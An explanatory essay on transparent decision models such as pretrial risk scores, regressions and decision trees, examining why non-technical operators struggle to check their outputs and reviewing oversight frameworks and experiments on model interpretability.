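# Transparent algorithms and operators without technical knowledge: why they struggle to check the output, and what helps

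## What a transparent model is and what its operator must check

A transparent model is a decision tool whose rules a person can write down in full and follow by hand. Examples include scores that add up points, short decision trees and regression formulas with a few terms. Courts use such tools to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and lenders use them to score credit applicants. By contrast, some large neural networks have billions of parameters, and even their developers cannot trace a result through them by hand.

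The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, says that rule-based systems and decision trees have a clear advantage in high-stakes decisions because people can understand how they work, which means they "naturally facilitate effective human oversight". Whether that holds depends on the operator, the person who receives the model's output in a particular case and may accept, change or reject it. The EDPS uses the word only for someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system, but the person who receives the output may have neither and must still decide what to do with it.

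Suppose a pretrial officer in an American county court has to recommend whether to release a man before trial. Police arrested him last night, and the officer's screen shows "failure to appear: 4". The 4 comes from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score used in Kentucky, Utah and elsewhere. Its rule is public. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a leaflet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which publishes guidance on the tool, lists nine factors, such as a prior conviction or a missed court date in the past two years. Factors more strongly associated with an outcome earn more points for it, and the total for failure to appear is converted to a score from 1 to 6. An officer with the table of points could work out the score by hand, but that would not show whether 4 is right for this man, which is harder to judge.

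### From the case file to the output

Transparent models have a few basic parts. Inputs are the facts used in the calculation, such as age or the number of missed court dates. Weights are numbers that set how much each input counts. Designers either choose them or compute them from records of past cases. The output is the result of the calculation. A threshold is a cut-off, often one that turns a number into a category, such as "high risk" for any score at or above it.

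Suppose the man is 24, has missed two court dates and has another charge pending. Four common kinds of model would treat him as follows, using weights invented for this example.

A points score might give 2 points for a pending charge, 1 for each missed date up to three, and 1 for being under 25. He gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 points out of a possible 6. If the threshold for "high" is 5, the screen shows "high". Designers can also drop the weights and count each item as present or absent, which gives him 3 out of 3. *How Risk Scores Are Built*, a training page by Hamilton, a professor who develops risk assessments, describes both methods and warns that the same inputs can produce different scores depending on how the designers combine them.

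Linear regression also adds things up, but its weights come from a calculation that brings the formula as close as possible to what happened in past cases. It might look like this:

risk in percent = 20 + 8 × missed dates + 12 × pending charge − 0.5 × age

A pending charge counts as 1 and its absence as 0, so the man's result is 20 + 16 + 12 − 12 = 36 percent. The ICO's *Annexe 2*, a table of algorithm types from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, rates linear regression as highly interpretable because the relationships are straight lines. One more missed date adds 8 percentage points, whoever the person is. But a straight line can also give impossible results for extreme cases, such as minus 10 percent for a 60-year-old with no missed dates or pending charge. Logistic regression, a related method, avoids this by passing the sum through a function that keeps the result between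 0 and 1.

A decision tree uses a sequence of tests instead of weights. In this example, the first test is whether the person has missed a court date in the past two years. If not, the result is "low". If so, the second test is whether another charge is pending. The result is "high" if there is one and "moderate" if there isn't. The tree rates the man "high" after two tests, without using his age.

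An additive model also adds up contributions from each input, but it uses curves instead of straight lines. The result is a starting figure plus the height of each curve at the person's value. With a starting figure of 12, the man might get 6 for his age, 14 for two missed dates and 10 for the pending charge, for a total of 42 percent. The first missed date could account for 9 of those 14 points and the second for only 5, a pattern that a single weight cannot express. The explainable boosting machine is an additive model whose curves a computer learns from data in many small steps. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the American standards institute NIST, reproduces a model of this family for hospital readmission after pneumonia. Each input has its own plot of risk, and inputs that act jointly in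 pairs need a heatmap, so the user has to read graphs as well as add numbers.

Anyone can verify all of these results by hand. But the regression gives 36 percent and the additive model gives 42 percent, and checking the arithmetic doesn't show which figure is more accurate for this man.

### Comprehensible to whom

A person may be unable to follow a model even if its form is simple. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a strict test that he called simulatability: a person should be able to take the inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. He argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable by that test. A tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He wrote that some researchers also require each part of a model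 to have a meaning that can be put into words, such as a tree branch that reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". A model with heavily processed or anonymous inputs fails this requirement, even if its formula is short.

A model that passes such tests has objective comprehensibility, which means that someone with the relevant training could follow how it reaches its output. This is a property of the model, but its definition implies a certain kind of reader. *Perspectives-Observer-Transparency* (2024), a paper on modelling people who interact with machines, explicitly requires that a transparent model's inner workings be comprehensible to "an observer with sufficient system knowledge".

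A model is subjectively comprehensible to a particular operator when that person, with their own knowledge and available time, can follow it well enough to judge its output. Theorists of opacity take a similar approach in more general terms. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), for example, treats a system as opaque only relative to a particular agent. The explainability gap is the difference between objective and subjective comprehensibility.

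An analyst and an officer can both read the complete regression formula and compute 36, but even with a single line of arithmetic, their understanding can differ widely. The analyst knows that the 20 at the start has no meaning of its own, since it is the result for a person with a clean record who is zero years old. The officer may well take it for the basic risk that everyone carries. The analyst also knows that the 8 for each missed date is an average over past cases, that it depends on what else is in the formula, and that it may not hold for someone who missed both dates for the same reason. The officer sees the 8 without knowing any of this.

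People may also misjudge how well they understand something, so researchers need to measure tested and perceived understanding separately. They measure tested understanding with questions that have right and wrong answers, and perceived understanding by asking people how well they understand or how clear an explanation is. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), an experiment on systems that make recommendations to groups, measured both. The tested score was the share of six questions that participants answered correctly. For the perceived score, participants rated two statements about their own understanding before and after those questions, and the analysis used the later rating. The timing matters because a hard quiz may change people's opinion of how much they know.

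Self-rated and assessed understanding can also be compared item by item. Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, asked people to explore a screen with a diabetes risk estimate and to rate from 1 to 5 how well they understood each part of it, including the risk percentage. They then interviewed the participants about the same parts and scored the answers. Unlike scores from a fixed answer key, these scores depend on the researchers' judgement, but an interview can reveal a misreading that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire.

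Users' ratings are easy to collect, and studies of explanations often rely on them. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) argues that researchers should not do so without objective measures. The paper notes that its evidence covers only users with no expertise in machine learning or in the subject of the decision, and it leaves open that experts' ratings may be more useful.

### Making sense of a score and judging it

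An operator must be able to both understand and evaluate an output, according to Barot (2024) in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, an article for LINC, the research unit of the French data protection authority. Understanding a score means knowing its scale and the thresholds that count as critical. The operator then evaluates the output by judging whether it is relevant to the case, and accepts it, rejects it in favour of their own opinion, or replaces it with a corrected version.

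Even understanding the PSA's output takes some work. According to Stanford Law School (2019), raw totals run from 0 to 7 for failure to appear and from 0 to 13 for new criminal activity, and the tool converts each to a score from 1 to 6. Up to fourteen totals for new criminal activity share six scores, so two people with different totals can get the same score. Points for violence become a flag that is present or absent. Kentucky requires risk levels, and its version of the tool shows levels such as low, moderate and high instead of the numbers. The score ranks people by risk and is not itself a probability, so an officer who reads a 4 as "four chances in six" has misunderstood it.

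Knowing how an output was produced is different from knowing what it means. Broniatowski illustrates this with a car's check-engine light. The light may have come on because the car's computer detected an irregular flow of fuel, but to the driver it means that the car needs a mechanic. A driver can know either of these things without knowing the other. Similarly, an officer may know every factor behind a score of 4 without knowing whether the court regards that score as a reason to hold someone.

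The operator must also evaluate whether the score is right for the case, because a correct sum can still be wrong for it. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) limits the tool to adults who have been arrested and booked into jail and whose case is still open. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018) excludes people charged with something they did while already in prison, such as assaulting another inmate. The formula would still produce a number for such a prisoner, and checking the addition would not reveal the error. To see it, the officer has to know something about the tool's purpose that the sum doesn't show.

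Sometimes the model lacks a relevant fact about the person. Broniatowski describes an imaginary system that advises doctors on antibiotics for upper airway infections. For one patient, it multiplies each symptom by its coefficient, adds the results, calculates a 5 to 10 percent probability that the illness is bacterial, and recommends no antibiotics. A doctor who recognises that this patient is especially susceptible to bacterial infection may accept the calculation but prescribe antibiotics anyway, because the calculation leaves out that susceptibility.

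Numerical scores are particularly hard to evaluate. Barot observes that to assess whether a score is valid and propose another, the operator would in most cases have to reproduce the inference that led to it. Anyone can check the label "cat" by looking at the photograph, but there is nothing comparable to look at for a score of 4. It is not yet known whether the man will appear in court, and even afterwards the outcome proves little, since a risk of 36 percent is compatible with either result. An officer who thinks the score should be 3 has to go back to the facts, decide which of them count and by how much, and add them up again.

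Barot has in mind machine-learning systems, where the operator often cannot retrace the inference at all. With a transparent model the operator can, but this is only a limited check, because applying the same rule to the same file gives the same number. The officer can find an arithmetic error by retracing the calculation, and a false entry by also comparing the file with the court's records. Retracing will not reveal a fact that the rule doesn't take as input, or a weight that is wrong for people like this man. To find those problems, the officer needs a way to estimate the risk from the facts of the case without the model, but the court adopted the tool to supply a reliable estimate of that kind.

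### Four measures of checking

Studies of operators use several measures of what people do with an output, and these are easy to confuse. Simulation means predicting the model's output for a given case. A researcher can test it by giving the officer the weights and a new file. Error detection means noticing that an output is wrong. Overreliance means accepting a wrong output. The EDPS connects it with automation bias, the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. An override is an operator's decision to depart from the output.

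An operator who can simulate a model may still miss an error in its output. Suppose one of the two missed court dates belongs to another man of the same name. An officer who knows how the points are scored will predict 5, see 5 on the screen and feel reassured, although the correct total is 4, which is below the threshold for "high". A colleague who has never seen the weights, and so cannot simulate the model, will suspect the result at once if she knows that the man has missed only one hearing.

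An operator who detects an error may still not override the system. The EDPS points out that operators may hold back for fear of the consequences if the system's recommendation later proves correct. Operators may also override a system without having detected an error. Broniatowski allows that a doctor might accept that a bacterial illness is unlikely and still prescribe, to be safe. And an officer who correctly senses that a score is too high may replace it with one that is too low by a larger margin.

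Simple counts can mislead for the same reason. Suppose 10 of 100 files carry a wrong output. An officer who accepts every output shows overreliance in all 10. An officer who rejects every output shows none, but has detected nothing and has thrown away 90 sound results. An officer who overrides 10 files at random catches one error on average, while a perfect checker overrides exactly the 10 that are wrong. The court's log would record a 10 percent override rate for both the random overrider and the perfect checker, and only someone who knew which outputs were wrong could tell them apart.

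## Conceptual analysis: why knowing the rule is not enough to judge the result

Opacity has several causes, and publishing a tool's rule removes only some of them. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises three that Burrell identified in a 2016 paper on machine learning. A company or government may conceal how the system works, the user may lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or the system may combine too many variables for human reasoning to keep up.

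A points score with a public table removes secrecy as an obstacle. The table has to be public, since a vendor can keep even a five-line formula secret. The score also removes scale as an obstacle, because most people can manage a few additions. Technical illiteracy remains, but it is easy to overlook because the operator never has to read code and can do every sum herself. She may still not know why one factor earns 2 points and another earns 1, or how often people with a given total turn out as predicted, and she can't learn either from the table.

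### Whose abilities transparency assumes

Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which require different skills from the reader. Simulatability, the ability to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, requires only patience and arithmetic if the model is small. Lipton adds that "small" can refer either to the model or to the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with thousands of branches is too large to understand as a whole, but each case passes through only a few of its tests. An officer can therefore confirm how the tree reached one person's result without knowing how it treats other people.

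Decomposability requires each part of a model to have a meaning that can be put into words. This assumes that the reader knows what a weight means, and weights are less stable than they look. In Lipton's example, the weight for vaccination in a formula for flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the formula also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Suppose a clinic has records for 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people. Of the older people, 800 were vaccinated, and 10 percent of them caught flu, compared with 20 percent of the 200 who were unvaccinated. Of the younger people, 200 were vaccinated, and 2 percent of them caught flu, compared with 4 percent of the 800 who were unvaccinated. Vaccinated people had half the risk in both age groups. But 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people caught flu and only 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated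 people were old. A linear regression that predicts flu from vaccination alone would give vaccination a weight of +1.2 percentage points. If the designers add age group as a second input, the weight becomes −6 percentage points. Both formulas fit on one line and come from the same records, but a reader who took the +1.2 at face value would think the vaccine causes flu.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that computed the weights. For linear models, a mathematician can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on new data. That proof is useful to someone retraining the model, but it hardly helps an officer judge a single file.

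None of these abilities would have revealed the problem with a model Lipton describes, which predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, presumably because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have treated them less aggressively. A statistician could check every step of the calculation without objecting, but a doctor would probably question the negative weight for asthma at once.

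### What an operator needs to know

An operator needs at least six kinds of knowledge to judge an output. The table applies them to a claim that has received 5 points on an invented scoring system for benefit fraud.

| What the operator needs to know | Example | Does the published rule supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scale | Scores run from 0 to 8, and the office flags any claim with 5 or more | Yes |
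| The arithmetic | 3 points for a new bank account and 2 for an address shared with another claimant | Yes |
| The statistical meaning of a weight | The 3 points reflect a pattern in past claims and depend on the other factors in the score | No, only the number |
| The error rate | How many flagged claims turn out to be honest | No |
| What the model leaves out | The claimant's reason for changing banks | In part |
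| The facts of the case | Whether the claimant really lives at that address | No |

The rule only partly helps the operator identify relevant facts that the score omits. Because the rule lists every input, she can see that the score does not use the reason for changing banks. But she will see that this matters only if she already knows that honest people change banks for ordinary reasons. An omitted fact may also affect the score indirectly, through an input that tends to accompany it. For example, poverty is not in the table of points, but poor people may share addresses more often.

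### A thousand benefit claims

Suppose this invented office receives 1,000 claims, of which 50 are fraudulent. The score flags 80 percent of the fraudulent claims and 10 percent of the honest ones, which makes 40 correct flags and 95 false ones. Only about 30 percent of the flags are correct, so a caseworker reviewing a flagged claim is probably dealing with an honest person.

She could add up the points correctly without learning this. The 30 percent depends on the share of fraudulent claims the score flags, the share of honest claims it flags, and how common fraud is. The rule contains none of these figures. If 200 of the 1,000 claims were fraudulent and both flagging rates stayed the same, there would be 160 correct flags and 80 false ones. Two-thirds of the flags would then be correct, although the points, the threshold and the caseworker's screen would be unchanged.

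An accuracy figure might even mislead her. The score classifies 895 of the 1,000 claims correctly, since it flags 40 fraudulent claims and passes 855 honest ones. If she hears that the tool is "about 90 percent accurate," she may well assume that 90 percent of flags are correct. But accuracy also counts the honest claims that are passed, so an office that flagged nobody would be 95 percent accurate.

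If she investigated every flagged claim and heard how each case ended, she would notice after a few dozen that most were legitimate. She would still know nothing about the 10 fraudulent claims among the 865 that were not flagged, because nobody investigates unflagged claims. Even if she knew the 30 percent figure, she would not know whether the claim in front of her was one of the 40 fraudulent ones. To find out, she would have to ring the claimant and learn, for example, that he opened the new account after a divorce.

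### Knowledge is one condition among four

A caseworker who knows all of this may still be unable to prevent a wrong decision. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by four conditions, all of which the overseer must meet:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections.
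- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation, including the risks, the ways to intervene and the likely effects of each.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions might understand the system perfectly and use that knowledge to override high rankings of applicants of colour.

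Sterz and colleagues match sixteen features of systems, people and workplaces to these conditions. They list inherently transparent algorithms under "system understandability", which in their scheme contributes only to epistemic access. Training can contribute to all four conditions. Several other features affect epistemic access, including expertise in the subject, time pressure, and whether the overseer forms her own view before seeing the output. Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who sees a high risk score first will notice the evidence that fits it. A visible list of points may make this worse, because it directs the caseworker to the facts that count against the claimant.

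They also observe that having to explain an override can discourage overseers from making one. An overseer who thinks she has no good explanation may let a wrong output stand. Transparency could add to her difficulty, because the score comes with reasons, while her doubt may rest only on how the claimant sounded on the phone.

The framework is a definition supported by argument, and its central term, "sufficient", is deliberately vague because different jobs require different amounts of knowledge and power. It therefore does not specify how much an agency's caseworkers must know. But it shows why the EDPS's claim that understandable models "naturally" make oversight easier needs qualifying, since a model's form affects only one of the four conditions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), based on design workshops and research on job design, is consistent with the four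 conditions and adds that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely.

### Checking a model that outperforms its checker

Agencies often adopt a score because they expect it to predict better than their staff can, and then ask the same staff to check it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, identified this problem in industrial plants, where operators supervised automatic controls. She called the operator's task "impossible". She argued that a computer works faster than the operator, uses more variables and applies more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can at most judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the two disagree.

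A transparent model solves the problem of speed, and Bainbridge recommended something close to one. She wrote that if operators must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and criteria that they can follow, at a rate they can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. An operator who disagrees with a decision can then trace it back to the step where her reasoning differs from the computer's.

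Suppose the caseworker believes that a flagged claimant is honest. She checks the 5 points and finds them correct, but this does not settle whether she or the score is right. If her judgement is less accurate than the score on average, her disagreement is only weak evidence that the score is wrong.

However, the task is less hopeless than Bainbridge suggests, because averages hide differences between cases. Lipton points out that it matters which cases a model gets wrong. People lose little by giving up control if the model makes mistakes only where they do too, but human supervision may always be worthwhile if it makes mistakes in cases that people get right. The caseworker who has heard about the divorce knows something that the score does not use, and she may be right to trust herself in this case even if the score does better across all 1,000. She needs experience with claims to recognise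 such cases.

Automation can erode that experience. Bainbridge wrote that operators develop working knowledge of a process only by using it and seeing the results, and that they remember little of the theory they are taught in a classroom without practice. She worried that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A caseworker who assessed claims for ten years before the score was introduced has seen what fraud looks like, whereas a new recruit may have seen only claims with a number attached. Making people write things down does not necessarily help. Plants required operators to keep logs to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same could happen in an office that makes caseworkers copy each factor's points into the file.

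Her argument is based on control rooms and cockpits, where an operator may have to act within seconds. A caseworker has more time but may not learn for months, if ever, whether she was right.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. One example is a program that determines whether a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze herself or trust the program. If the program highlights a path, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding the path may take an exhaustive search, but the time needed to check it grows only with its length. However, a path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no other way out.

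Unlike the highlighted path, the weights of a transparent model describe how the model decides. Fok and Weld class model coefficients with explanations of this kind, which they argue typically do not let anyone verify what the model has decided. Weights that match the reader's intuition may only confirm what she already believed, and she may explain away weights that contradict it. At best, she notices a factor so out of place that she disregards the recommendation.

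Fok and Weld compiled earlier experiments covering 29 decision tasks. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer in five of these, including maze solving and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that it did not in the other 24, which included pretrial detention and lending. In 21 of these, the pair failed to beat both the person and the AI. In the remaining three the pair did beat both, but it also did so when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. Verification and success matched closely, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies by their own judgement, and the list mixes transparent models with opaque ones. More recent evidence is limited but points the same way. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites a 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues in which explanations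 designed to make checking easier reduced overreliance and improved performance.

Some outputs are also easier to verify than others, whatever the explanation. *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) contrasts a mole that an algorithm classifies as cancerous with a job applicant it classifies as a good candidate. A biopsy can settle whether the mole is cancerous, but even if the applicant does well in the job, the employer may have rejected somebody better. Benefit fraud is more like the mole, because an investigation, though costly, can often establish what happened. So the most useful explanation of a fraud score may be the evidence behind a point, such as the other claim from the same address. The caseworker can check that evidence, although a shared address does not prove fraud.

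Robbins also describes a loan rule that approves anyone who earns more than 5,000 euros a month, and anyone who earns more than 3,000 and has no debt. It rejects everyone else. Anyone could explain any of its results, but Robbins calls the rule "clearly problematic". An applicant with 5,100 euros a month and ruinous debts would get the loan, and a bank clerk could trace exactly why. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which describes why a reasoner reached a judgement, from a justification, which shows why the judgement is a good one. They make this point about explanations of opaque medical systems, but it applies equally to the clerk, whose explanation of the loan doesn't justify it.

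### The case for transparent models

An opaque model would leave the clerk worse off. Developers often explain such models with a second program that approximates them, so the operator has to question the explanation as well as the output. Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

Hatherley and colleagues report that Rudin also rejects the common belief that simple models must be less accurate. She argues that simple models can perform about as well as neural networks when the data are structured and the inputs have a natural meaning, as they often do in medicine. Simple models may even be more accurate in the end, because a team that understands its results can process the data better in the next version. She would keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable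 model can match their accuracy. Buijsman notes that several studies have looked for a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability and did not find one.

Some medical ethicists disagree. London, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Patients may suffer if a simpler model is less accurate, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits offset that harm. Hatherley and colleagues reply that a system benefits patients only through what doctors do with it. Doctors may reject or misuse a system they do not understand, so a less accurate but interpretable model could sometimes produce better results.

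Buijsman makes a similar argument about high-stakes decisions in general. He accepts for the sake of argument that only outcomes matter, but argues that an accurate system does not guarantee good outcomes, because people follow it when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Explanations also help people to contest decisions. A claimant may accept every fact in his file and still object to the reasoning, for instance because a shared address should not earn 2 points in a town full of shared houses. He can do so only if he knows the rule. But Buijsman concedes that the argument from outcomes would not count against an opaque system that led to better results in practice despite these difficulties.

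These are good reasons to prefer a transparent model, but many of its advantages help people other than the operator. The data scientist can improve the next version, and the claimant can contest the points. The doctor who questions a weight draws on years of medical training. A caseworker without comparable knowledge can retrace the sum and catch a false entry, which is useful, but most of the errors in the benefits example would remain.

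Buijsman proposes changing what the operator has to do. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI. An employee who rejects a claim can give her own reasons. The benefits office could likewise pay the 865 unflagged claims and pass the other 135 to caseworkers without showing them the points, so that they investigate claims instead of judging scores. The office would need to check a sample of the paid claims, as the insurer does, to have any chance of finding the 10 fraudulent ones. Caseworkers might also guess that a claim reached them because the score had flagged it, so their judgement would not be entirely independent.

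### A fixed form and a mixed audience

If the operator does have to judge the score, the form of a transparent model can itself be an obstacle. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, observe that designers who build a separate explanation for a model can fit it to the audience. They can use words or pictures, and they can list the most important inputs or describe what would have changed the result. They have much less choice when the model serves as its own explanation. A decision tree, for example, is presented as a tree even to readers who don't know how to read one. Sokol and Vogt accept that people can grasp small trees and short formulas, but only "given relevant technical and domain knowledge".

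In an experiment that Bell and colleagues published in 2022, people looked at a picture of a decision tree and had to name its most important input. They tended to choose the one that the tree tested first, which can be wrong. For example, a tree might first test whether a claimant is under 25 and then, on both branches, flag the claim if the bank account belongs to someone else. For a claimant with someone else's account, age makes no difference to the result. A caseworker who misreads the tree in this way might check the claimant's date of birth instead of who owns the account.

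The objection is strongest against an office that gives people only the rule, with no help in using it. Sokol and Vogt also describe ways to adapt a transparent model. A program can extract short rules from a large decision tree, or compare two neighbouring end points to show what change would have led to a different result. These explanations come directly from the model's structure, so they describe it accurately, which an approximation of a black box may not do. The benefits office could keep the table of points for its auditors and show the caseworker one sentence: "Without the shared address, this claim would score 3 and would not be flagged." She would then know which fact to check first.

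Sokol and Vogt's position paper reports no experiment, and they decline to recommend particular forms for particular audiences, so experiments would have to test whether such a sentence helps. Even the best version could explain only the rule. The caseworker would still need another source to learn that about 70 percent of flags are false, or that this claimant changed banks after a divorce.

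## Experiments with laypeople who can see the whole model

If a visible rule helps people catch a model's errors, it should help most when the rule is short and the error is obvious from the facts on the screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested such a case in four experiments. With help from a linear regression, 3,800 online workers in the United States estimated what apartments had sold for. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they collected any data.

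### The pricing task

Every participant saw eight facts about each apartment: the numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, the square footage, the maintenance fee, the days on the market, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, while others had one that used all eight. About half of each group saw the model's weights, and the rest saw only the price it produced. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which the two models gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. They assigned participants to the versions at random, so if one group did better than another, the presentation of the model was almost certainly the reason.

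The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group of about 250 who worked without a model. The others first priced ten practice apartments with the model's help, learning the sale price after each one. They then priced twelve new apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and made their own estimate. The guesses measured how well participants could simulate the model. The gap between a participant's own estimate and the model's price, which the researchers call deviation, measured how closely the participant followed the model. A small deviation was usually sensible on the ten ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate on average than the participants, but it was a mistake on the last two.

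### One bedroom and three bathrooms

Participants who saw the weights of the two-input model could work out every price themselves:

price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts $260,000, which gives a price of $1,516,000. With one bathroom, the price would be $816,000, so the formula adds $700,000 for two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment.

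| Apartment | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Square feet | Price from the formula | Sale price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the practice apartments | 1 | 1 | 750 | $840,000 | $849,000 |
| Next-to-last test apartment | 1 | 2 | 750 | $1,190,000 | $649,000 |
| Last test apartment | 1 | 3 | 726 | $1,516,000 | None (the researchers invented it) |

The practice apartment in the table and the next-to-last test apartment are the same size. The formula's price for the one with the second bathroom is $350,000 higher, but that apartment sold for $200,000 less.

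The arithmetic is correct in every row. The weight of $350,000 came from real sales, and homes with more bathrooms usually have more bedrooms too, so the weight presumably reflects more than the value of a bathroom. The two-input formula doesn't use bedrooms. The eight-input model does, but it also adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, so it cannot account for a third one being worth little to somebody with one bedroom. It priced the last apartment at $1,475,960. Every practice apartment with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms, so participants had never seen the model fail in this way.

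This error is still easy to catch. The participants had the relevant facts in front of them and needed only an ordinary idea of what makes a home valuable, whereas the caseworker in the benefits example had to ring the claimant to learn about his divorce. Some of the model's other errors were far harder to spot. One test apartment with three bedrooms and two bathrooms sold for $2,530,000, which is $560,000 more than the formula gives, and nothing in its description is odd.

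### What people did with the weights

Participants who saw the model's two weights predicted its prices more accurately than any other group, so they understood the model best as measured by simulation.

However, participants who saw the two-input model and its weights did not follow it more closely. On the ordinary apartments, their estimates were about as far from the model's price as those of people who had the eight-input model with its weights hidden. The researchers chose a sample size that gave them an 80 percent chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they would probably have noticed a large effect. Participants who saw the two weights reported being more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the second experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

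Every group that had a model priced the three-bathroom apartment higher than the group without one did. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than those who could not, even though the $350,000 that caused the error was on their screens.

The result for the apartment with two bathrooms is less clear. How far people's estimates deviated from the model's price did not differ significantly between those who saw the weights and those who didn't. But when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared the estimates with the real sale price, people who saw the weights made larger errors. These two findings are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price and the model's price can move away from one only by moving towards the other. The three-bathroom result is firmer, and later experiments found it again.

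Having a model helped overall. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model made smaller errors than those without one, although they would have done even better by copying its price. On the two-bathroom apartment, laypeople were more accurate than the model, but those who had seen the model's price were less accurate than those who had not.

People from other parts of the country may not know what $1.5 million buys in Manhattan, so for the second experiment the researchers divided the prices by ten to match typical American homes, which made a bathroom worth $35,000, and recruited 750 new participants. The pattern was the same. People who saw two weights were best at guessing the model's price but followed it no more closely than the others did, and people who saw weights corrected the three-bathroom price less than those who didn't. For the two-bathroom apartment, the difference in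 correction was again not statistically significant.

In both experiments, the people who saw all eight weights were the least accurate at guessing the model's price for ordinary apartments, strayed furthest from that price, and made the largest errors in their own estimates. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned tests. It still matters because tools in use often have more than two inputs. The Public Safety Assessment has nine factors, although its points are small whole numbers and easier to add than dollar amounts.

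### Estimating before seeing the model

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced all twelve apartments before hearing of any model. They then saw each apartment again, with their first estimate and the model's price on the screen, and could revise their estimate.

This design allowed the researchers to measure weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's price, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a price of $1,500,000 and settles on $1,150,000 has moved half the distance, for a weight of 0.5. Deviation doesn't measure this, because a person whose first estimate was already close to the model's price will have a small deviation without having taken any advice.

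Weight of advice was not significantly higher with two visible weights than with the hidden eight-input model. Presenting the hidden model as a "Human Expert" made no significant difference to weight of advice either. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the two unusual prices about as much as people who did not, so the earlier harm from visible weights did not appear.

In a small trial run before this experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price immediately before they saw the model's price. Unexpectedly, those who were shown the model's two weights gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's price. The researchers suspected that these participants had learned the weights from earlier apartments and were applying them to new ones. They needed first estimates that the model had not influenced, so they changed the design. An office may face the same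 problem if it asks a caseworker to judge each claim before she sees the score, because her judgement will be independent only until she learns to add up the points in her head.

### A warning about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested whether people who see the weights simply fail to notice the bathrooms. All 800 participants used the two-input model, and again only some saw the weights. The researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's price. They used two apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the 726-square-foot one and another of only 350 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,140,000. For these two, half of the participants saw a red message that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account.

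Without the message, people again stayed closer to the inflated prices of both apartments when they could see the weights. The message led people to move further from the model's price on average, and among those who received it, seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. The gap disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996), but seeing the weights may still have been a slight disadvantage for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

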